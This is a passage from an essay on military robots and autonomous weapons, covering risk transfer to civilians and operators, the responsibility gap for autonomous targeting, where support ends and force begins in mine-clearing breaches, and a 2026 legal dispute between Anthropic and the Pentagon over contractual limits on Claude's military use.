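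Most of this evidence concerns aircraft. A breaching package would not make a war free of casualties, because the soldiers who go through the lane it opens are still at risk. Supply robots could have a larger political effect by making it easier to keep an isolated outpost going for years. Even so, few people would withhold body armour from soldiers to make politicians more careful, and a law or a vote in Congress is a fairer restraint.

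### Who bears the risk instead?

The sociologist Martin Shaw has described a "risk-transfer" way of war, in which Western governments protect their own troops in ways that put civilians in more danger. One of his examples is NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, in which most NATO aircraft stayed above about 15,000 feet, beyond the reach of many air defences. NATO lost nobody in combat, and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths from the bombing.

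Those figures don't show how many civilians would have lived if the pilots had flown lower, and a ground invasion might have killed more. Ground robots also let an army get closer than high-flying aircraft do. A commander can send a cheap machine up to a house to find out who is inside before anybody fires. But because robots keep soldiers out of danger, the commander can also attack more often, or in places where a crewed force would have turned back. The effect on civilians therefore depends on the commander's orders as much as on the machines.

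Some of the risk moves to the soldiers who run the robots. At Fort Polk, radio signals revealed where the opposing force was dropping off its machines. Near Kupiansk, Ukrainian soldiers loaded robots by hand within easy reach of enemy drones, and Russia's Rubikon drone units specialise in hunting Ukrainian drone crews. Mechanics and relay teams are also useful targets, because one workshop may keep dozens of robots running. The Washington Examiner opinion article *It's time machines take the risks our soldiers shouldn't* points out that machines "do not leave behind a family", but the people who load and repair them might be killed and leave one.

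These soldiers are combatants, so the enemy may lawfully attack them. An operator who works from a flat in a town therefore puts the neighbours at risk, and the law of armed conflict requires armies, where feasible, to avoid placing military targets in densely populated areas.

An operator 40 kilometres away is still much safer than a sapper in the lane, so robots probably reduce the total risk to soldiers. To confirm this, an army would have to count the operators, loaders and mechanics it loses for each lane opened or ton delivered. No army seems to have published such a count.

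### Can anyone fairly be blamed?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. He argues that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates for that responsibility.

Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use weapons that learn from experience and make their own choices, because there is no suitable person to blame when one attacks the wrong target. The programmers can't predict or control everything the weapon does, and they may have warned that it could make this mistake. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame an officer for a decision that the officer could not control. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because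 it can't suffer and so can't be punished.

The most common reply is that the commander is responsible because they chose to take the risk, just as an officer who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is responsible for the bites without having chosen the victim. Sparrow anticipated this reply. He accepts that commanders are responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but thinks the comparison with shells weakens the more a weapon really decides for itself.

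Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), proposes dividing responsibility between the developers and the commanders who set the conditions for the weapon's use. This fits the way armies buy and use equipment, but it can leave a dozen people each with a small share. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare these weapons with other engineered products, for which a society sets a tolerable rate of failure. If a weapon meets a strict enough standard, some of the deaths it causes may be nobody's fault, as with some bridge accidents, though whoever set the standard must still defend it.

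Sparrow's argument is strongest against a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. It is much weaker against a munition that spends 20 minutes searching one valley for tanks, because its testers and commander can know reasonably well what it might hit. An officer who sends the same munition over farmland for six hours takes a reckless risk and can fairly be blamed for it. The remaining gap in responsibility is mostly practical, because poor records may leave investigators unable to prove who was at fault.

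The argument doesn't apply to remotely operated robots, to software whose target nominations a person properly checks, or to supply robots, which don't choose whom to attack. But a supply robot also needs an owner who is accountable if it runs somebody over.

### From support to force

Critics also worry that soldiers who accept robots for carrying water will soon accept them for killing. A robot with the same chassis and driving software can carry stretchers or a gun, and the Modern War Institute lists breaching obstacles, clearing mines and direct fire support together as jobs for ground robots. Crews who approve route changes all day may approve a strike in the same way.

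Armed robots can also be converted for unarmed work, as when Kopach's unit in Ukraine turned machine-gun robots into supply carriers. Shared hardware makes it easy to arm a robot, but whether an army does so depends more on what it needs most and what its rules allow.

A breach is a harder case because it combines support and force in one operation. Suppose a scout drone finds mines at the edge of a field and a bunker whose machine gun covers them. Software marks the bunker as a target, probably using the same camera and the same kind of recognition program that found the mines. A robot clears one mine, and an attack drone hits the bunker so that the robot can continue. The sappers' safety depends on all of these steps, including the strike, so calling the whole package "engineering support" would be misleading.

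Mine clearing and targeting differ in whom a mistake can harm. A robot that mistakes a rock for a mine wastes an explosive charge, but if targeting software mistakes a cellar full of villagers for a bunker, the strike may kill them.

A more useful test would therefore be whether a machine's mistake could kill someone whom no person had decided to attack. By that test, an army could automate the search for mines and most of the clearing, once it had confirmed that nobody was in the lane. Attacking the bunker would require a separate human decision. The US Army War College's *Successful Large Scale Combat Operations Require Artificially Intelligent Breaching* proposes that soldiers validate and redirect a breach remotely "as necessary". That may be enough for clearing mines, but if one approval of the whole plan also covered every target the software found later, no person would have decided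 to attack the bunker.

A separate approval takes time, and the bunker may be firing on the breach force while the officer checks it. A commander could speed this up by approving known positions before the breach starts, so that only new ones need a decision on the spot.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Rules like these can be removed without changing the machine. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require it. In February 2026, a supplier and the Pentagon fell out over who may set such limits.

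The supplier was Anthropic. US defence agencies had used its language model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

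Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them, and said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them.

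The Pentagon's case was about authority. An official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (Thubron, *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*). The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). If so, the dispute was over who could rule out a future use, not over a weapon the Pentagon planned to build.

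Each side had a reasonable concern. A company that trains a model may know more than its customer about how the model fails. But the statement gave no failure rates, and a claim about large general-purpose models is weak evidence about a narrow weapon such as the radar-hunting Harpy. The Pentagon could reasonably fear a wartime argument over what counted as "fully autonomous". Amodei defined such weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely, which might leave out a turret that fires by itself under supervision, though the Pentagon's directive counts that turret as autonomous.

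On 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department shared OpenAI's principles on human oversight of weapons (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over 'supply chain risk' designation*).

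Hegseth's announcement barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic. But the formal letter in March covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal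 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

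On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He described broader limits than the two restrictions in the court record. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although it had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

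The cases concern free speech, fair process and the government's power over its suppliers, and neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are reliable or morally right. The Army could face the same problem with the companies that make its driving and recognition software. It would do better to settle any limits in the contract, before a brigade depends on the robots.

### Where informed people still disagree

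Even perfect test results would not settle every disagreement. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. Someone who holds this view objects to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Arkin would accept such a machine because more innocent people would live. Better recognition software makes the choice harder, because more people would then die if a human had to make the decision.

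People who care mainly about results disagree about the long-term effects. Some expect cheap machines to lead to more small wars, while others expect fewer soldiers to die and fewer crises to escalate. A survey experiment can measure a change in opinion within minutes, but it can't show how a government with thousands of robots would behave over ten years. Historians may eventually be able to show this, though other political and technological changes will make the robots' effect hard to isolate.

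Anthropic and the Pentagon both accept that the country may need fully autonomous weapons, but they disagree about who decides when the software is good enough. A supplier knows its model, a commander knows the mission, and Congress answers to voters, but only Congress has not yet set a rule.
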